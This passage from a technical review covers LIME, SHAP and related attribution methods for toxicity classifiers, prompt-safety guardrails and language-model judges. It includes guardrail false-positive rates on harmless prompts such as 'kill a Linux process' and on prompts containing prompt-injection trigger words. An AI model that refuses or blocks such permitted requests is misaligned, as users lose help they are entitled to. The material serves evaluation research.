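| kill, process | 0.20 | 0.3375 | −0.1375 |
| kill, Linux | 0.30 | 0.3875 | −0.0875 |
| process, Linux | 0.05 | −0.1125 | +0.1625 |
| kill, process, Linux | 0.15 | 0.1875 | −0.0375 |

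The usual measure of fit is R². *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the total squared variation of the scores. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than a constant has an R² of 0. Here, R² is 1 − 0.14375 ÷ 0.44875, or about 0.68, so the surrogate leaves roughly a third of the variation unexplained.

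The coefficients have the right signs, but taking their sizes literally can give wrong scores. The README file in LIME's code repository tells users to read a coefficient as the change in probability when the word is removed. In its example, removing two words with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11 from a post should lower the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.33 (the file incorrectly gives 0.31). If the developer reads the coefficients for the Linux prompt this way, removing "process" and "Linux" should raise the score from 0.15 to 0.50, but the scorer returns 0.80. Removing "kill" should lower it to −0.15, which is impossible for a probability.

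The error is largest for "kill" alone, which suggests that the effect of "kill" depends on whether "process" is present. Adding "kill" raises the score by 0.475 on average when "process" is absent, but by only 0.125 when it is present. If the developer adds a fourth term to the surrogate that applies only when both words are present, its coefficient is −0.35 and R² rises to 0.82. LIME does not add such terms by default, but the developer already has the scores of the altered texts and can check the ones the surrogate predicts worst.

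Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the original text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the model and showing that estimate to the user. With each explanation, the LIME library returns R², which measures this fit, and the simpler model's prediction for the original text. A developer should check both before quoting any coefficient.

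### Why KernelSHAP gives different numbers

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes KernelSHAP's least-squares problem as very close to LIME's. KernelSHAP drops the limit on the number of words, weights the altered texts differently, and forces the surrogate to match the scorer on the complete text and on the fully masked one. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's choices heuristic. The equal-weight surrogate violates local accuracy because it misses the complete prompt's score by 0.0375.

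The weights differ most for texts with few words left. LIME picks the number of deleted words first, so it produces versions of every length equally often, and the kernel then decides how much each length counts. For KernelSHAP, the comparable figure is the weight of one text multiplied by the number of texts of that length. For a text of ten distinct words, this gives:

| Words left | LIME, default width | KernelSHAP |
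|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

KernelSHAP weights nearly empty texts as heavily as nearly complete ones. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) points out that LIME instead gives very little weight to texts with few words left. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley kernel with LIME's exponential one and found that the choice strongly affects how non-linear effects are divided among features.

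In the Linux prompt, for example, "kill" changes the score by +0.70, +0.15, +0.25 or +0.10, depending on which other words are present. The equal-weight surrogate gives the average of these four changes, 0.30. The Shapley value is 0.333 because it counts the first and last changes twice as much as the middle two.

Game theorists call the plain average the Banzhaf value. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that LIME without a penalty approaches it as the kernel gets very wide, and approaches leave-one-out as the kernel gets very narrow. LIME's default for text lies between these extremes. If its sampling and weights are applied to the eight scores, the coefficients settle at about the values in the second row:

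| Weighting | "kill" | "process" | "Linux" | Prediction for the complete prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.19 |
| LIME's default for text | +0.11 | −0.26 | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Very narrow kernel (leave-one-out) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

KernelSHAP gives "kill" three times as much credit as LIME's default does, although both use the same scorer and the same eight scores. The default barely uses the change in score from the empty text to "kill" alone, because the empty text has a weight of only 0.0003. It also underestimates the complete prompt's score by half, because that prompt is only one of 5,000 rows. R² doesn't reveal these problems, since it is about 0.69 for LIME's default, measured with the default's own weights, and 0.68 for the equal-weight fit.

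Three-word prompts are an extreme case, but the reason for the gap applies to longer texts too. A kernel that favours nearly complete texts is better for a developer who wants to know how small edits would change this prompt's score. KernelSHAP is better for checking whether the scorer overreacts to a word in isolation, or when the attributions have to add up.

Narrowing the kernel is a risky way to get a more local explanation. Gaudel and colleagues applied the tabular version of LIME to a wine classifier and reduced the kernel width from the default of 0.75 to 0.1. All the coefficients became zero, because nearly all the weight fell on the original input, leaving almost no other data to fit the regression to. They solve this by sampling inputs in which features are partly faded out, which works for images but not for text, because a word cannot be partly present.

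### Guarantees for simple scorers

Nobody knows the true reasons for a large guard model's scores, so LIME's coefficients can't be checked against them. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore analysed scorers so simple that the right explanation is obvious. They used the LIME library's default method for text as of October 2020, without the step that selects a few words.

They first proved that as the number of altered texts grows, the coefficients approach fixed values that depend only on the scorer, the text and LIME's settings. However, the proof doesn't show that 5,000 samples are enough. The number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default width it contains a factor of e¹⁶⁰, a number with 70 digits. The number actually needed is surely far lower, but the theorem doesn't provide it.

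When two scores are added together, LIME's coefficients for the total are the sums of its coefficients for each score, apart from sampling noise. Shapley values add in the same way.

For a scorer that returns 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word a coefficient of 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also studied a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these three words large positive coefficients, with the largest for "food", and gives the other words coefficients close to 0. The theory's predictions matched the results of 100 LIME runs with the default settings on a review of 35 distinct words.

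The third kind of scorer multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a fixed number and adds up the results. TF-IDF is high for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection it comes from. With a very wide kernel, LIME ranks the words correctly, but its coefficient for each word is about 1.36 times the word's contribution to the score. The coefficients are too large because the scorer rescales the TF-IDF values of the remaining words each time LIME deletes words.

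These results show that LIME doesn't fail on trivial scorers, but they don't extend to a transformer, whose response to one word can depend on all the others. Mardaoui and Garreau also found no principled way to choose the kernel width. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction (a negative coefficient) at an effective width of about 0.1 and for it above 0.2.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

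The documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, calls generating altered inputs the main issue with LIME. Deleting words from a film review may leave "movie bad", and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unpredictably to such a fragment. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with other words so that every version is a fluent sentence.

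For each version of the text, LIME-LLM first decides which words to keep. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, must copy these exactly and may write new words only in the gaps. An earlier method, LLiMe, let the language model paraphrase freely, which changes vocabulary, grammar and tone at once and makes it hard to tell which word affected the classifier's output. LIME-LLM produces only 20 versions per text, all from one call to the language model. In ten of them, the model chooses words that should leave the classifier's label unchanged. In the other ten, it tries to flip the label, and the prompt forbids it to replace an important word with a synonym. LIME-LLM then fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but weights each version by its similarity to the original in both wording and meaning.

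Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers (small language models from 2018) with 50 texts from each of three datasets, covering the sentiment of film reviews, hate speech and grammatical errors. People had marked the words that justified each label. The measure is the probability that a marked word receives a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so random attributions would get 0.5:

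| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP, hierarchical method | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients (needs access to the model's inside) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets, but the results for ordinary LIME are strange. Its score of 0.255 on grammar means that it systematically ranked the marked words below the others. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to the broken sentences, but those should push the score towards 0.5, not far below it. With all signs reversed, LIME would have scored 0.745 on grammar and 0.664 on hate speech, better than LIME-LLM.

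The library's default settings could have caused a reversal. By default, the library explains class 1, which usually means "acceptable" in the grammar dataset, but all the sentences tested were unacceptable. The same mistake on the film reviews, half of which were positive, would give a result near 0.5. This is only a conjecture, but Mihaila and colleagues say they used the default parameters. They also give the default kernel width as 0.75, whereas the text explainer's default is 25. The large reported gains over LIME therefore need replication. This problem does not affect the comparison with SHAP, where the lead is between 0.05 and 0.15.

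Agreement with marked words is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Mihaila and colleagues included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the test gives little evidence of whether the method can find shortcuts behind wrong scores. The method may even hide some shortcuts, because it preferentially masks words that already seem important and relies on a language model's prediction of what would change the label. The result also depends on which language model is used. On hate speech, it was 0.550 with GPT-4.1 and 0.659 with Gemini 3 Flash.

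Responses in safety tests often run to hundreds of words, but twenty versions can determine separate coefficients for at most 19 words unless the fit includes a penalty. A language model may also refuse to rewrite harmful text. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech examples, which Mihaila and colleagues attribute to safety filters.

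## What do SHAP and LIME show when applied to toxicity and prompt-safety classifiers?

SHAP and LIME usually attribute most of a toxicity or prompt-safety classifier's score to a few alarming words. Few studies of safety classifiers test whether these explanations are faithful or only plausible. Islam and Surdeanu compared both methods with reference labels for individual words, and both matched the labels poorly, but these results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they appear to be.

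### The guardrail study

A guardrail is a filter that checks prompts before a language model answers them. Islam and Surdeanu trained DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained a base version with 86 million parameters and a large one with 304 million, each on three datasets in turn. AEGIS2.0 includes jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. WildGuardMix merges several open collections with real user queries. ToxicChat consists of real chatbot prompts, of which fewer than 7% are unsafe.

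All scores in the study are F1 scores for the unsafe class, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe items that the system flags. When tested on prompts from the same dataset it was trained on, the large classifier scored 87.4 on AEGIS2.0, 87.1 on WildGuardMix and 74.5 on ToxicChat, so LIME and SHAP were applied to competent classifiers.

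LIME was run with 1,500 altered versions of each prompt and at most 25 words in the surrogate. For SHAP, the values of each word's fragments were added together. The reference labels only mark words as safe or unsafe, so a word was counted as marked unsafe if its attribution was above a cut-off, chosen to give the best F1 on separate development data.

The competitor was their own system, LEG (lightweight explainable guardrail), which uses one DeBERTa model to label both the prompt and each word in it. LEG learns the two tasks together, so its training data must include word labels. Training also penalises some word-label mistakes more heavily, depending on how unevenly the word appears in safe and unsafe contexts. A word that has appeared 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones scores (90 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.8. The extra penalty applies only when the word's correct label in the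 current prompt matches its usual one. A mistake on "kill" therefore gets the extra penalty in a question about murder, but only the ordinary penalty in a question about a computer process. The extra penalty helps only modestly, as the full version did better in 22 of 36 comparisons with a version that lacked it.

They also trained a plain word labeller, a DeBERTa model that learns to label words and never judges a prompt. For the large models, trained and tested on the same dataset, the word-level F1 scores were:

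| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Word labeller | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

SHAP beat LIME in 16 of the 18 combinations of model size, training set and test set. LEG's lead is less reliable on unfamiliar data. When the large models were trained on ToxicChat and tested on WildGuardMix, LEG scored 38.1, compared with 47.9 for the word labeller and 30.6 for SHAP.

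LEG needs much less computation than LIME. The large version labels a prompt and its words in about 15 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip. At that speed, scoring LIME's 1,500 versions of a single prompt one at a time would take about 22 seconds, although batching would shorten this.

### What the reference labels measure

To get the word labels, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt is considered safe and, separately, why it is considered unsafe. They kept a pair of answers only if neither answer was based on the wrong assumption, and then labelled the words that appeared in both. This produced word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix and 86% of those in ToxicChat.

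One of their examples is "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". GPT-4o-mini named "hack" and "steal personal data" both times, but "account" only once, so four of the twelve words are labelled unsafe. If SHAP marked "hack", "steal" and "account", two of its three words would match the labels and it would miss two labelled words, giving an F1 of 57. If the classifier did react to "account", SHAP would be right to mark it, but the test would still count it as an error.

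Harmless prompts cause the same problem. In the Linux example, SHAP rightly credits "kill", but the reference labels would mark every word of such a prompt as safe. More than 93% of ToxicChat's prompts are safe, which may be one reason why LIME and SHAP have their lowest scores on that dataset.

The plain word labeller beats SHAP by 24 to 30 points on the three datasets, even though it has no classifier decision to explain. Its advantage is that it learned from GPT-4o-mini's labels, and LEG learned from labels of the same kind. The F1 scores therefore measure agreement with those labels, not faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) had warned that training systems to write explanations from human examples favours convincing explanations and doesn't guarantee faithful ones.

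The labels also may not match human judgement. One expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the expert's agreement with GPT-4o-mini was 0.54 for AEGIS2.0, 0.55 for WildGuardMix and 0.44 for ToxicChat. Most disagreements were about how much of a phrase to mark, such as "kill" or "kill someone". LEG's F1 against the expert's labels was 66.1, 58.4 and 50.4, which is 13 to 17 points lower than against GPT-4o-mini's. The samples are small, but part of LEG's lead probably comes from having learned to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's way of labelling. Islam and Surdeanu did not include LIME or SHAP in this check. People don't agree closely with one another either. In the hate-speech posts that Mihaila and colleagues used, agreement among three annotators on which words mattered was only 0.46.

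LIME's and SHAP's results are hard to interpret partly because the scoring uses a single cut-off for attributions. SHAP values must add up to the change in score, so the same change can be split among few words or many. If a prompt raises the score by 0.80 and two words contribute equally, each gets 0.40, but if sixteen words contribute equally, each gets 0.05. A cut-off of 0.20 marks both words in the first case and none in the second.

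The study also lacks a chance baseline. Marking all twelve words of the hacking prompt would give an F1 of 50 on that prompt without using any explanation method. Safe prompts would lower the overall score, since every word marked there is an error. Without such a baseline, readers can't judge how good LIME's 31.7 is.

Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG's explanations by masking the words it had marked most confidently and classifying the prompts again, and they concluded that the explanations are faithful. For the large model on AEGIS2.0, F1 fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. On WildGuardMix it fell only from 88.0 to 77.7 with three words masked, so the classifier's decision often didn't depend on those words alone.

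To support that conclusion, they would also have needed to mask random words for comparison, because removing any three words from a short prompt may damage it. They did not run the test on LIME or SHAP either. Both methods are built on masking, so they could well do better on this test than they did against GPT-4o-mini's labels. LEG's design doesn't establish the conclusion either, because the prompt label doesn't depend on the word labels, even though both are computed from the same internal representation.

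LEG looks like the better choice for a developer building a new filter who wants it to highlight roughly the words a reviewer would. It can't replace SHAP or LIME for auditing an existing scorer, because it explains only its own decisions.

### SHAP on a classifier of harmful comments

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared individual explanations of a classifier's correct decisions with those of its mistakes. They trained RoBERTa, another small text-reading model, on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection from news websites. They counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score in the dataset was at least 0.5. To explain the classifier's decisions, they used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's internal gradients, but not LIME.

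The classifier was right on 94% of 4,000 test comments. That makes it look better than it is, because only 316 of the comments were toxic, and a program that labeled every comment harmless would have been right on 92%. The classifier caught 196 of the toxic comments, missed 120, and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

In the correctly flagged comments they examined, SHAP gave high credit to explicit insults and emotionally charged words. They found these explanations intuitive. In the false positives, SHAP again credited isolated words, such as profanity or political terms, although the comments as a whole were labeled non-toxic. One such comment sarcastically calls Hillary Clinton "Lady" and says she enjoys looking down on the "poor, deplorable masses". Some readers would call that toxic, so the label may be as debatable as the classifier's verdict.

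The toxic comments that the classifier missed tended to be indirect or rhetorical. Their attributions were weak and spread over many words, as one would expect if the classifier had detected no signs of toxicity. A developer therefore can't use these attributions to find the phrase that the classifier should have flagged.

SHAP attributed most of the score to a few charged words whether the classifier was right or wrong, so a concentrated attribution doesn't by itself indicate an error. The developer still has to read the comment and decide whether the highlighted word has its usual meaning there.

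Dhara and Sheth chose representative cases by hand, favouring confident predictions, and do not report how often each pattern occurred. They acknowledge that they judged the explanations by reading them and did not measure faithfulness. They could feasibly have run SHAP on all 118 false positives and all 196 correct detections, which would have shown whether the top word holds a larger share of the credit in the mistakes. Without that comparison, the study only suggests a hypothesis about this classifier's errors.

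For the same classifier, Integrated Gradients spread credit over more of the text. In one comment that the classifier confidently and correctly labelled non-toxic, the method ranked "away", "war" and "to" highest. How concentrated the evidence looks therefore depends partly on the explanation method. Dhara and Sheth interpret the difference as greater sensitivity to context, but without a faithfulness test, the wider spread could equally be noise.

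### Trigger words

Older work had reported similar patterns. *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (Wang and Chang, 2022) applied LIME to a toxicity detector based on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and published twelve examples. In two errors, profane or insulting words seemed to have misled the detector, and in two others it flagged harmless posts because of a hashtag and other innocent words. But it also correctly passed two posts that contained slurs, so trigger words did not always decide the result. The detector was only slightly better than chance, so explanations of its decisions are a poor guide to how stronger classifiers work.

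Authors can mistake a highlighted trigger word for proof that the classifier works. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) describes a post that received a hate probability of 63%, which LIME attributed mainly to a sexist insult and the word "yall". The paper calls both words strongly offensive or derogatory and concludes that such explanations confirm that the model can tell harmful intent from general context. But "yall" means "you all" and is common in Southern and African American English, so the explanation probably exposed a shortcut. If LIME is right about this post, the classifier may have learned to treat a dialect as a sign of hate.

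Part of the emphasis on single words comes from the methods themselves. *xList-Hate* (2026) objects that SHAP and LIME explanations of hate-speech classifiers are "inherently lexical", meaning that they reveal correlations with words but give little insight into how a decision relates to a definition of hate speech. A list of word weights cannot show that an insult is a quotation or that a threat is a joke.

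Developers can also look for trigger-word errors without any attribution method, by giving the scorer harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Islam and Surdeanu tested their classifiers on XSTest, a benchmark of this kind that includes questions about killing a computer process. The large classifier wrongly flagged 33.6% of the harmless prompts after training on AEGIS2.0, 12.4% after ToxicChat and 6.4% after WildGuardMix. The architecture was the same each time, so the difference came from the training data. Training with word labels, as in LEG, reduced these rates to 22.0%, 11.2% and 1.6%, but the smaller model's rate after training on AEGIS2.0 rose slightly, from 38.8% to 40.0%.

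These are the same plain classifiers that LIME and SHAP explained in the word-label comparison. Islam and Surdeanu did not run the two methods on XSTest, which has no word labels. Doing so would have been informative, because a classifier that wrongly flags a third of such prompts very likely overreacts to particular words, and a useful explanation should show which ones.

Newer guardrails make fewer of these errors but still make some. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its system, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on WildGuardMix, slightly fewer than the 6.4% flagged by the plain large classifier trained on the same dataset.

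*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a model's instructions. The false-positive rates of several guard models rose with the number of trigger words:

| Guard model | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.65% |
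| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.88% |

The percentages correspond to small counts, such as four prompts for Qwen3Guard and one for Llama Guard 3, so the ranking of the lower rows means little. ShieldGemma had no false positives, but any scorer that rarely flags anything will have few, and ShieldGemma missed many harmful responses in the comparison by Eiras and colleagues.

Such tests find only errors that someone thought to look for, but attributions can suggest words that nobody would have listed, such as "yall". Identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" are the best-studied case. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that some attribution methods reliably identify predictions that would change if the comment named a different group.

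### When SHAP and LIME agree

Researchers sometimes run both methods and treat agreement as confirmation. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ben-Misandry* for a classifier that detects hostility towards men in Bengali comments. GPT-4.1 wrote all 5,000 comments in their dataset, which are divided into six classes. The best classifier averages the outputs of two language models and correctly classified 96.6% of 500 test comments.

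They show the SHAP attribution for one comment, which the classifier had assigned to the class for female-supremacist remarks and attempts to derail discussion of men's issues. The word for "custody" received the most credit, and it is also the word most characteristic of that class in the dataset, according to a simple frequency statistic. They report in a single sentence that LIME found the same top words, but don't say how many comments or words they compared.

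Nipu and colleagues consider the agreement between SHAP, LIME and the frequency statistic to show only internal consistency, because all three draw on the same synthetic comments. GPT-4.1 may use a narrower set of stock themes for each class than real people do, and the classifier may have learned those themes as shortcuts. Their own results make this plausible, since a much simpler classifier that uses only short sequences of characters was right on 91.8% of the test comments. Surface vocabulary is therefore nearly enough to tell the classes apart.

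If the classifier uses "custody" as a shortcut, SHAP and LIME should both show this, so their agreement is not evidence that the classifier detects hostility.

Agreement between SHAP and LIME is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Both methods depend on masking, so a classifier that responds oddly to broken sentences can distort both explanations in the same direction. And when one word dominates a score, almost any method that removes words will rank it first. Attribution is harder when words interact. In the Linux prompt, for example, SHAP gives "kill" the largest of the three attributions, while LIME's default settings give it the smallest.

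A better check would use text that GPT-4.1 did not write, which Nipu and colleagues leave to future work. "Custody" would be a good word to start with because it also appears in the dataset's neutral comments about men's issues. Those comments are among the ones the classifier most often confuses with hostile comments.

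## What changes when the score comes from a language-model judge or a checklist?

SHAP and LIME are easiest to use on small classifiers, which score a short text in milliseconds and return the same number every time. A language-model judge often grades long responses, each altered version requires another call to a large model, and repeating a call with the same text may return a different score. Developers explaining a judge's score therefore have to work with larger pieces of text, make fewer calls and allow for noise. If the judge fills in a checklist, they can also divide the score among the checks instead of the words.

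Suppose a judge takes two seconds to grade a 400-word response with 20 sentences, and the calls run one after another. Scoring LIME's default of 5,000 altered versions would take almost three hours. SHAP's hierarchical method, which needs roughly n² scores for n words, would take nearly four days to reach every word. Leaving out one sentence at a time would take 21 calls, including one for the full response, or 42 seconds.

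A language-model judge's verdicts can vary a lot when it repeats the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two judges repeatedly compared the same pairs of responses in 29 tasks, with temperature, the setting for randomness, at 1.0. They changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on the MT-Bench benchmark, but it gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

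Averages over many texts are much steadier than scores for single texts. In *MÖVE* (2026), GPT-4o mini graded samples of 200 instances ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. This helps an evaluator who reports an overall rate, but it doesn't make attributions steadier, because each one explains the score of a single text.

### Sentences as features

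*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME and SHAP to models that summarise a document or answer questions about it. Its framework, MExGen, splits the text into sentences, phrases and words with a grammatical parser. It calculates attributions for the large units first, then divides only the most important ones. In the example of 20 sentences, it might split the most important sentence into six phrases and recalculate with 25 units (19 sentences and 6 phrases).

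MExGen offers three methods in which the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of units: leave-one-out, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but uses only five or ten altered versions per unit and removes only a few units at once. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by combining each unit only with its neighbours. With ten versions per unit, C-LIME would need 200 calls for the 20 sentences, 250 for the 25 mixed units, and 4,000 if all 400 words were treated as features.

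MExGen rescales the attributions so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is −1, then uses the rescaled values to select which units to divide. The top sentence therefore always qualifies for division, even if removing it hardly changes the score, so the developer should check the original values too. If a response gives the same dangerous instruction in two sentences, leave-one-out may give both almost no credit, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

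MExGen also lets users exclude parts of the input from masking. For a judge, the developer would exclude the grading instructions, because masking them would change the judge's task.

### Turning a text answer into a number

Attribution methods need a number to explain, but language models return text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that converts the text into a number a scalarizer. If the model reveals its probabilities, they use the average log-probability of the original answer,

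S(x) = (1 ÷ ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the altered input and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. S falls when the altered input makes that answer less likely.

If the model returns only text, MExGen removes parts of the input and uses a "scalarizer" to score how closely the new answer matches the original. In one example, a model answers the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" from a short biography. When the input contains "Born and raised in Houston", the model gives its original answer, which scores 1.0. Without "and raised", it answers only that she was born in Houston, which scores 0.4. Without the whole phrase, it replies that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01.

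The explanation depends on the scalarizer, the function that turns the model's output into a number. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the rankings of text units based on log-probability correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on the five text comparisons.

A judge's numerical rating is simpler to explain in one respect, because it needs no conversion. If a judge answers with a single label such as "unsafe", the formula reduces to the log-probability of that label. But the formula is a poor choice for the many judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict. In a 200-token reply, a one-token verdict makes up only 1/200 of the average. Scoring the verdict token alone doesn't solve this, because the formula keeps the original reasoning in place. If that reasoning argues that the response is dangerous, the verdict will probably still be "unsafe", whatever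 the developer has masked. It is better to rerun the judge on each altered text, so that it writes new reasoning, and record the new verdict.

A text similarity measure may treat opposite verdicts as nearly the same answer, because "The response is safe" and "The response is unsafe" share most of their words. Converting the verdicts to 0 and 1 avoids this but loses the detail that probabilities would provide.

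To test MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the units with the highest attributions, up to 20% of the text's tokens, and measured how much the output changed. C-LIME, L-SHAP and leave-one-out all beat SHAP's hierarchical method in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBART on short news summaries, C-LIME scored 13.6, L-SHAP 13.8, leave-one-out 13.1 and the hierarchical method 9.4. Leave-one-out, the simplest of the three, was nearly as good as the other two, which is encouraging for developers who pay for each call. However, the models in these tests wrote summaries and answers and did not grade responses for harm, so the results may not carry over to safety judges.

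### Shapley values for a scorer that changes its mind

Shapley values add up to the change in score only if each subset of features has one fixed score. Suppose a response has two sentences, A and B, and a judge rates its harmfulness from 1 to 10. The judge gives the empty response a 1, B alone a 2 and both sentences together an 8. It gives A alone a 6 on the first call and a 4 on the second.

With two features, each attribution is the average of two changes. If the developer makes a new call whenever the formula needs a score, the first answer may go into the calculation for A and the second into the one for B:

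A: ½ × (6 − 1) + ½ × (8 − 2) = 5.5

B: ½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × (8 − 4) = 2.5

The attributions add up to 8, but the rating rose by only 7. This is because the score of A alone counts positively for A and negatively for B, and the two answers used for that score no longer cancel out.

Naudot and colleagues prove that efficiency, the property that attributions add up to the total, can fail in this way. Symmetry and the null-player property still hold, but only in a weak sense. The null-player property, for example, gives a sentence zero attribution if it never changed a recorded score. With a noisy judge, that will rarely happen, even for a sentence that has no real influence.

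They fix this by storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it, which restores all three properties and saves calls. In the example, storing the 6 gives A 5.5 and B 1.5, while storing the 4 gives A 4.5 and B 2.5. Both pairs add up to 7, so the developer can't tell from the total that the judge was inconsistent. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is in use.

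The cost depends on how many subsets the method needs. For ten sentences:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New call for every score in the formula | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| One stored answer per subset | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three sentences | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values for three neighbouring sentences while keeping all the others in place, then moves along one sentence and repeats, averaging the results across windows. In a four-feature example by Naudot and colleagues, with a window of two, the attributions add up to 1.25 instead of 2.

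Averaging several judge calls for each subset makes the attributions steadier, but they will add up exactly only if the developer stores each mean and reuses it instead of drawing new answers. With five calls per subset, this would take 5,120 calls for ten sentences. The developer can also report how much the judge's answers varied, which the attributions don't show.

### Dividing the verdict among the checks

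Some checklists fail an output if any check fails. Credit for the verdict is then harder to divide than with a simple count, because several checks may fail at once. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, treat the checks as the players in a Shapley game. They keep the output and the judge's answers fixed and ask what the verdict would be with only some of the checks.

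Let F be the set of checks that the output fails. The value function is

v(S) = 1 if S contains at least one check from F, and 0 otherwise

where 1 means that the output fails. A check outside F never changes the verdict, so it gets 0. A check in F changes the verdict only if it joins before every other member of F. In a random order, each member of F is equally likely to come first, which happens with probability 1 ÷ |F|. Each failed check therefore gets

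φ = 1 ÷ |F|

The general Shapley formula gives the same result. In an example with four checks, A to D, checks A and B fail. A changes the verdict when it is added to the empty set, C alone, D alone, or C and D together. The weights of these four subsets are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, which sum to 1/2.

Asgari and colleagues work through an example with four checks and five outputs, each of which has a label saying whether it is correct or flawed:

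| Output | Label | Failed checks | Share for each failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | flawed | A | 1 |
| R2 | flawed | A, B | 1/2 |
| R3 | flawed | B, C, D | 1/3 |
| R4 | correct | D | 1 |
| R5 | correct | none | none |

They call a share "catch credit" if the output is flawed and "blame" if it is correct. A check has a unique catch if it is the only one that fails a flawed output. The totals are:

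| Check | Catch credit | Unique catches | Blame | Effect of deleting only this check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 1 | 0 | R1 wrongly passes |
| B | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | none |
| C | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | none |
| D | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | R4 rightly passes |

A, B and D each fail two outputs, so counting failures would not tell them apart. The credits add up to three, the number of flawed outputs the checklist caught, and the blame adds up to one, the number of correct outputs it failed. The developer can safely delete either B or C, but if both are deleted, only D still catches R3. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating after every accepted change.

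The calculation needs no new calls, because the judge has already answered every check. It assumes that the judge's answer to one check doesn't depend on which other checks are on the list. When Asgari and colleagues put the same checks into shorter or longer lists, 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, compared with up to 3.2% when they reran the judge without changing the list.

The formula also holds for more lenient rules that depend only on how many checks fail. If a rule fails an output only when at least two checks fail, the failed checks are still interchangeable and share a total of 1. But the shares explain only how the answers led to the verdict. To find out why the judge answered No to check D, the developer would have to mask parts of the response and run that check again.

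### How much the checklist decides

Asgari and colleagues tested how checklists affect verdicts on security reports. They invented 12 cloud-computing environments with known weaknesses, and wrote correct and flawed reports about each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the usual judge, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the model-written checklists. With 24 correct reports, Sonnet's results were:

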